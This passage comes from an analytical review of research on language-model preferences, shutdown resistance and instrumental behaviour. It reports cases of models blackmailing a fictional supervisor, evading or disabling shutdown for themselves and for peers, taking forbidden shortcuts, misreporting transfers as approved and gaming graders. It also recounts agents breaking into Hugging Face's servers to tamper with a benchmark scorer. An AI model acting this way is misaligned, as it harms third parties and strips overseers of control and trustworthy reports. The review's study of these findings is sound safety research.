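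Some models' choices don't reflect any consistent attitude to time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the researchers set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the later payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, and raising that payment to $500,000 made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose sensibly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

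### Patience inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied what happens inside Qwen3-4B when it chooses between an earlier and a later payment. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. In activation patching, one of their methods, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another to see whether its choice changed. Four methods pointed to the region between layers 17 and 35, and several of them pointed specifically to the part of layer 24 that moves information between words.

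In this region, the activations for different time horizons lay roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, the activations separated into two groups that matched the model's eventual choice. Adding a fixed pattern of activations at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely. A slightly stronger change made the model's writing worse.

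Developers may therefore be able to adjust a model's patience without retraining it, but the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of financial choice. The same layers also hold unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. Qwen3-4B's activations distinguished between deadlines, but the deadlines often did not affect its choices, so finding a concept inside a model does not show that the concept controls the model's behavior.

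### The weights that models give to lives

Mazeika and colleagues used the same forced choices to estimate how models value different people's lives. They described outcomes involving various numbers of lives in different countries and found the utility of each. For each group X, they then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for that group. Two outcomes with the same fitted utility give an exchange rate. If the curve for one country is ln(N) + 2.3 and the curve for another is ln(N), one life in the first country has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

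Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a comparison of religions, it valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christians' lives. When the researchers compared years of healthy life for particular people and AI systems, GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. They note that a model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

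Exchange rates like these can make small differences in utility look large. On the curves above, a gap of 0.7 between two countries' utilities means one life in one country is valued the same as two in the other. A gap of 2.3 raises that to ten lives, and a gap of 4.6 to 100. A modest error in the fitted utilities could therefore change the exchange rate a great deal.

GPT-4o's answers are biased and sometimes selfish, but they don't show indifference to people, because its fitted utility rises with human well-being. Language models also tend to rank saving a life above receiving money. However, developers train models to express concern for people, so these answers are open to the same doubt as GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours.

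Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI power through force, with some exceptions. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without force, regardless of capability. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

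### How much the context matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each gave similar answers across these versions. None of the changes altered what the model was supposed to be doing.

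In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven world regions, and the models could reason briefly before choosing.

The overall order of the outcomes changed little between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. Human lives and self-preservation were among the least stable categories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

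Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another and compared the ratios across tasks. The largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest for a typical pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the smallest for human lives compared with money. Because these are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, they can't show directly how much GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure would change. But they show that a precise exchange rate measured in one setting is unlikely to hold in another.

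Rewording a question affects a model's answers less than changing the task does. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to rank countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Paraphrasing the question significantly changed 10% of the comparisons for one Llama model, while changing the writing task changed 37%. The researchers could not tell whether the model's preferences had shifted or it was predicting what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read.

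Adding a detail to the situation can have a larger effect. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" in a dilemma about a ban completely reversed the answers of models from the GPT-4 and Claude series.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

The models never had to wait for anything in the patience tests, and no lives depended on their choices about people. Mazeika and colleagues went slightly beyond having models pick a letter by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over to open questions, but the models still only had to give an answer.

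Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The options were political policies and lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so the models' stated preferences were again coherent.

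The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models, which were not told the promised outcomes, judged the texts in pairs.

The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since they produced the winning text 77% of the time when directly urged to make an effort. They also responded to some consequences. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work where no sponsor was mentioned.

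So a model may rank lives in forced choices without working towards that ranking as a goal. The unequal weights that models give to different nationalities are therefore weaker evidence of dangerous motives than they first appear, and the high rank that models give to saving lives is weaker evidence of concern for people. However, the models tested may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a preference that doesn't improve an essay could still affect a decision about whom to help. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 experiment, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

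## How language-model agents behave when shutdown or rules block their task

A model that only answers questions never has to act on its answers, so researchers can learn more by giving it tools and a task, then adding an obstacle, such as an approaching shutdown or a rule against the easiest solution. These tests measure propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do.

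### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2025; later version 2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

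He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more struck by what happened when the researchers told the models to comply. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It was still 67% when they told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when they told Grok 4 to put shutdown above everything else.

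Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous because the user wanted the model both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, but hadn't said which mattered more. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of runs when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 84% when the researchers told it to comply. It complied in all 1,000 runs once the instructions said that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out. The researchers counted even saving work first as a failure to comply. The clearer instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, even when the researchers told the models that newer ones would replace them.

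All three models also complied every time they were asked to shut down after finishing the maths. A model whose goal was survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then. Members of the two research teams have since agreed that the resistance to shutdown comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

On this explanation, the models resemble Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only because it can't fetch coffee afterwards. The result fits the convergence claim, but it also suggests that a plain instruction can override the tendency. People disagree about how reassuring that is. If developers can always tell an AI which of its instructions comes first, they can rule out resistance to shutdown whatever its task. However, they can't list in advance every action that would help with a task but that they would object to, and training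 on longer tasks may strengthen this kind of instrumental reasoning.

Thorstad thinks the maths test is weak evidence that AIs will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. It used a single harmless task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply. He also cites the effect of clearer instructions, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, though not on Grok 4. The test still shows that some capable models will work around a shutdown to finish a job unless someone clearly tells them not to.

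### Blackmail in fictional companies

Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would sacrifice a person's interests to their own goals. In the scenario that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that the leading models in this work resorted to blackmail at rates of 80% to 96%. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential information.

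An agent that gave human welfare enough weight would not have made the threat. But the result doesn't show whether the agent cares nothing for people or cares a little and values its goal more. Either kind of agent would harm someone when it was useful, but not for no reason. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how much the agent gained from the threat and see whether it still made the threat when the gain was small.

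The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, with an affair coming to light just as the AI needs something to bargain with. A model trained on human writing may continue the story as a novelist would. Other tests have a similar problem. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply in the Google DeepMind experiment, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When Gemini was instructed to comply, few failures remained, but 89% of them included such speculation.

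A model that is role-playing a ruthless AI can still do real damage if it controls a real email account. But if a model is role-playing during a test, the test is a poor guide to how often it would behave this way in ordinary use.

Blackmail rates also vary with a model's training and instructions. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the scenario with seven smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, while Llama 3.1 70B, nearly six times as large, did so in only 3%. Three of the models never did. Rates generally rose with size, but training mattered at least as much. Adding a few lines of instructions that encouraged a model to use personal information to achieve its goals also had a large effect.

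*From 8B to Frontier* extended the work to 22 models from nine developers, with scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have greatly reduced the behaviour in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But the study's discussion also describes the latest GPT and Claude models as very good at telling tests from real use, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in simulations with newer models from six developers. This kind of search is useful for identifying possible failures, but not for estimating how often they will occur.

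### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents misbehave in seven tasks that resemble ordinary computer work. Each task had an official way to finish and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention. The agent learned about both from the files, written policies and tools it found on the computer.

In one task, a team is running out of credits for its cloud services. The agent can scale services down and request an extension, or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, maintenance interrupts a software release, and the agent can pause the release or override the maintenance controls. In a third, the agent must submit an analysis before its computer goes out of service, and could interfere with the shutdown controls to keep the computer running. The remaining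 tasks involve auditing a ledger, submitting a computing job, preserving a model's training run and answering support tickets. The shortcuts available in these tasks include using somebody else's account and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on every task under each of eight conditions, 1,680 runs in total. A program checked what happened to the files and services, so the main results did not depend on a model's explanation of its reasons. The agent took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked condition, and the other counts in this table follow from the total and the differences it reports.

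| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but under observation | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but with a vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
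| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate of 5.1% is hard to interpret because it combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

The blocked condition is the most revealing because it forces the agent to choose between obeying the rules and finishing its task. When the official route is open, even an agent willing to break any rule has little reason to do so. The agents finished the task in 98.9% of those runs, almost always by the official route. Blocking that route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. In more than four out of five blocked runs, the agents still did not break the rule, and they usually left the task unfinished as well. Some may have tried to get around the rule and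 failed, since the shortcut took skill.

The rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions, but agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. If they had been pressing buttons at random, or repeating a pattern they associated with this kind of situation, its usefulness should have made much less difference. The difference is good evidence that the behaviour is instrumental, meaning that agents use the shortcut as a means to finish the task.

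Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect, but the official route was open in those runs, so they could succeed without breaking any rules. Raising the stakes while also blocking the official route would better test whether agents weigh the importance of a task against the rules, but the experiment did not combine the two.

The cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs overall. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, but with only 168 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 2%. The tasks about cloud credits, the software release and the computer going out of service produced 73 of the cases.

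Most agents that took a shortcut tried the official route first. In a review done largely by other language models, 83 of the 86 cases were judged to be genuine shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of these, the agent had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document describing the policy or its limits. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both faced a shortfall of 500 credits with no official way to cover it. GPT-5.5 reported the problem and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later.

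Some agents also gave misleading reports. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against the user's wishes.

Fairly simple changes reduced the behaviour. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three most troublesome tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Three changes each cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent of the policy, adding a specific rule to the prompt, and letting the agent finish by reporting that it was stuck. The reporting option removes much of the conflict between obeying and succeeding, since 14 of the 18 runs then ended in an accepted report, but a few agents still broke the rules when they had it.

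### Realistic settings and awareness of being tested

Hopman and colleagues (2026) also found low rates of misbehaviour in realistic settings. They looked for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, and tested whether agents would try to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the results depended heavily on short prompt additions that encouraged the agent to act independently. The two experiments counted different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

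Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes what appears to be the same study. The researchers attributed earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. The rate fell almost to zero without such language, which they noted companies almost never use in real prompts. The blackmail results are therefore less alarming as a forecast of ordinary use, but unusual cases remain a concern because a user can change an agent's behaviour a great deal by adding a few words.

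Researchers make tests realistic so that models won't notice they are being tested, but they can't easily check whether this works. A review of the runs in *Instrumental Choices* found 11 in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and it took the shortcut in only one of them. In one blocked task, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test. These cases are rare, but the review could detect only suspicions that a model put into words. Good behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, and so may bad behaviour if the model thinks the real task is to find a way round the rules.

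### One decision, two roles

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wanted a test that didn't rely on models admitting that they want to survive. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a new one that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but recommended replacing it when it played the replacement.

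Thirteen of the models had a rate above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and a version of Grok 4 scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, so a rate near 25% means little by itself. Random answers would also produce the opposite pattern, in which a model argues against itself in both roles, 25% of the time, but Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare.

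Models were most inconsistent when the two systems had nearly the same scores. They brought up the difficulty and risk of switching, which nobody had mentioned, when playing the old system, but dismissed those problems when playing the new one. Some reluctance to switch is reasonable, and models judging the two systems as outsiders also tended to keep the old one if the improvement was tiny. As the improvement grew, models in the outsider role began to choose the new system, while the most biased models still chose the old one when playing it.

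Role-play could also explain this behavior. A model may argue for whichever system the prompt tells it to be, without caring which one wins, as a lawyer argues for whichever side hires them. The effect of adding a line to the prompt gives this explanation some support. The table shows the results for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

| Addition to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
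|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across repetitions, so only its final figure is clearly different from the baseline. The standard version still favoured itself in about a third of scenarios after it was told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign of a robust bias, but it could also mean that a fairly small model was following the role in its prompt at the expense of the instruction.

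The bias also differs somewhat from what instrumental convergence predicts. An agent whose goal was to serve the company would recommend the better system, even if that system would replace it. A model that puts its own survival ahead of the company's interests is therefore playing a role or valuing survival for its own sake, unless it has some other goal that survival would serve.

A low rate can also be misleading. In a more realistic version of the test, with models' real names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that it may simply defer to challengers. If so, its answers would be consistent but not well judged.

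### Protecting other models and people

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect one another. A model had to grade another AI system's work or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job honestly would lead to the other system's shutdown. The model received no instruction to prevent this, only information about how well the two had worked together before. All eight models sometimes intervened, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying the other system elsewhere or behaving well only when people seemed to be watching.

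The models protected other AI systems from shutdown more often when those systems had been cooperative, but they also protected some that hadn't been. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal still obstructs the people in charge, but they know about it.

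Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when they had a partner. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another system was present and 1% when alone. Gemini 3 Flash's stated reason was that its partner would lose it if it were shut down. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why models behave like this. Possible causes include role-play, patterns in the training data and safety training that taught them too broad an idea of harm.

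*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models. It confirmed that they protected other systems, and mostly confirmed that they did more for cooperative ones, but the rates were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and they also changed when the original team reran the model with the same set-up. Across three stages of training, the total amount of misbehaviour in a fully open model hardly changed, although it copied other systems less often and pretended to comply more often.

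The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, with no significant difference. This is evidence against AI systems being especially loyal to each other. It is also evidence against complete indifference to people, because bending the rules to save someone's job did not help the model with its assigned task.

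Concern for others can therefore make a model harder to control. The result is hard to reconcile with the blackmail scenario, in which models harmed a person to avoid shutdown, unless how a model treats people depends heavily on how the situation presents them. One test involved a trusted colleague and the other an adulterous executive, but a model that gave all human welfare a steady weight should not respond so differently to them. However, the tests also used different models and offered different rewards for misbehaving, so they can't establish how steady any one model's concern is.

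Protecting a partner also doesn't fit the usual argument for convergence, since it conflicts with the assigned task instead of helping to complete it. *Instrumental Choices* provides more relevant evidence because the agents' behavior depended heavily on whether a shortcut was useful. It supports a modest form of what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, in which agents sometimes seek resources or control that would help with a task. But the convergence claim covers a very wide range of goals, while most of the shortcuts came from two models and three tasks, and no agent tried to gain more than its task required.

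### Why short tests say little about patience

Each run in *Instrumental Choices* had a limit of 160 messages and 30 minutes of working time. Even if an agent discounted rewards by half for every year of delay, a 30-minute wait would reduce a reward's value by only 0.004%. Its choices in the test would look almost the same as those of an agent that didn't discount at all.

Most of the tests also give the model no reason to wait. When a model learns that the next command will shut it down, its chance of acting later is close to zero unless it resists or expects a successor to share its goals. In the waiting model, such a high hazard rate makes even an extremely patient agent act at once. A better test would let an agent choose between a poor chance of success now and a good chance in a later session, and would vary the delay and the risk that the agent is replaced before then. Thornley's theorem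 about patience suggests another test, which would measure how much present output an agent gives up to avoid shutdown as the amount of work it could do afterwards increases.

A patient agent that was hiding its aims would probably behave well in all these experiments, because stolen cloud credits would be worth very little to it and discovery could lead to retraining. A low rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't rule out a treacherous turn. The misbehaviour that researchers did observe isn't evidence of one either, because such an agent would have little reason to take credits in a way that the finance department could see in its logs.

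The support-ticket task comes closest to testing for longer plans, because its shortcut is leaving hidden notes for a later session. Agents seldom took it, and that task and the three others outside the most troublesome group produced only 13 shortcuts in 960 runs. The notes would have helped with the next day's support work, so they would be weak evidence of whether an agent would wait years for a goal of its own.

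## What training runs and real incidents show

In the support-ticket task, agents seldom left notes for a later session. At OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a board they had made. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set up the situation to study power-seeking.

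### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

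Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without attacking the software. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then divided up the work of fooling the scorer or tampering with it. Agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they used previously unknown security flaws and login details found online to enter the company's servers and copy private data.

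The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had for full marks.

METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Many gave several reasons. Of the 100, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 getting credentials or other access that the group could share, and 21 helping other agents. The researchers did not have time to check the AI's labels in detail.

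### Access as a means to a score

The incident is stronger evidence for the convergence claim than the office tests, in which no agent tried to gain more than its task required. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and hoped to find something useful. OpenAI adds that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might help the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour.

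However, nearly all the agents were copies of one model working on the same kind of problem, so the incident can't show that agents with very different goals would behave alike. It also falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and neither company nor investigators describe any attempt to gain lasting control over people.

At least one agent weighed risks against benefits much as the theory assumes. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it minutes before handing in its work. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result.

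Other agents gave up their own chances by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the rest of the group information. Organisers looked for volunteers with little time left, and told some that they had nothing to lose because they had already seen the flag. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others called their choice altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score might volunteer once it expected to fail, but it would have no reason to volunteer just to help others. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation spread from training in which agents work together on shared tasks.

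### Waiting, and concern about harm

Agents sometimes waited, but not for long. They paused when another agent asked them to, and one tried to delay a risky experiment by two hours. Another considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, partly in case someone fixed the flaw the method relied on. An agent whose time was running out passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget.

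Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an agent that held back to have a better chance after the evaluation, or that planned for anything beyond it. This is only weak evidence that no agent had such plans, because none of the seven questions METR agreed to answer was about them. An agent that wanted a good score also had an obvious reason to act early, since its run ended when it submitted its work or used up its budget.

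The agents mentioned harm in their reasoning, but more often considered whether they had permission. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. The agent that had first found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. A few agents refused to take part at all.

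METR found that such concerns very rarely changed what agents did. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they nearly always meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

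This behaviour fits a concern for others that was usually too weak to outweigh the chance of a better score. A wholly indifferent agent would have had no reason to object to an email that might have helped it. METR does not say how many agents thought about harm to people rather than about breaking rules, so we can learn little from the incident about how much weight they gave to human welfare.

### How far the investigation could see

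METR had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had attached an innocent-looking description to a harmful file submission.

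Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the findings, objected that the investigators had not been free to ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. Without experiments that vary the circumstances, we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from impossible tasks, large budgets and the presence of many other agents. In its own later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and software it uses for ChatGPT. This supports the view that the setting matters a great deal, as it did in the blackmail experiments.

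The numbers also come from a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came almost entirely from those that found the message board. Of 100 attackers, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer, but this doesn't show how many agents with an impossible task would become attackers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped restrictions to cheat on tasks. Estimating how often such incidents happen would also require counting the runs in which nothing went wrong.

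### What training rewarded

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Such probing of the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

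This could happen without the model acquiring any lasting goal. Training might teach it a collection of tricks, each tied to a particular situation, or it might teach it to work out what the grader rewards and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart, and both can look like good behaviour. Whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model acts exactly like one that does what its developers want.

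Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and calculated

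gap = R(grader wants f, leaders oppose f) − R(leaders want f, grader opposes f),

where R is how often the model shows the behaviour f. A model that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sided with its developers a gap of −100.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

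| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after reading that graders reward finishing, so that belief did not make it dishonest. Believing that graders reward honesty did make it keep its word, so its honesty depended heavily on what it expected graders to reward.

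Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

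The results show that training can make a model more responsive to reward, but not how strongly o3 sought reward after safety training or whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

### Reward now and goals for later

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an agent that wants a high reward on the current episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to grading. Such an agent may cheat, lie or attack a server to raise its score, but it does not care what happens after the episode.

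Suppose an agent near the end of a task can use its last hour either to raise its chance of passing from 80% to 90% or to hide a copy of itself that has a 1% chance of eventually gaining lasting control. A reward-seeker improves its work, because the copy would do nothing for its score. An agent with a goal for the distant future might value lasting control 1,000 times as much as passing. If passing is worth 1 to this agent, the better work is worth 0.1 and the hidden copy is worth 10, so it hides the copy.

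A reward-seeker has no reason to wait years for a takeover, protect its goals from later training or help a successor. An agent with long-term goals may have reason to do all three, and may also seek high rewards during training to protect its goals. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

The reasons the agents gave for attacking Hugging Face fit reward-seeking better than a patient plan. Their activity was conspicuous and led OpenAI to shut down the internal model, which an agent hoping to act years later would have tried to avoid. But their willingness to fail for the benefit of others doesn't fit classic reward-seeking.

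Reward-seeking may also be easier to manage. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could give a reward-seeking AI what it wants as long as they don't catch it acting dangerously. With a good peaceful alternative to takeover, the AI would have less to gain from disempowering them. But Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives centred on scoring well could still lead to human disempowerment. An agent that could secure its reward only by seizing control of the grading process would have a reason to do so, and longer tasks would give it more time.

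### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on many kinds of task, partly so that they learn general skills instead of narrow tricks. *Physics of RL*, an online post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the post's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

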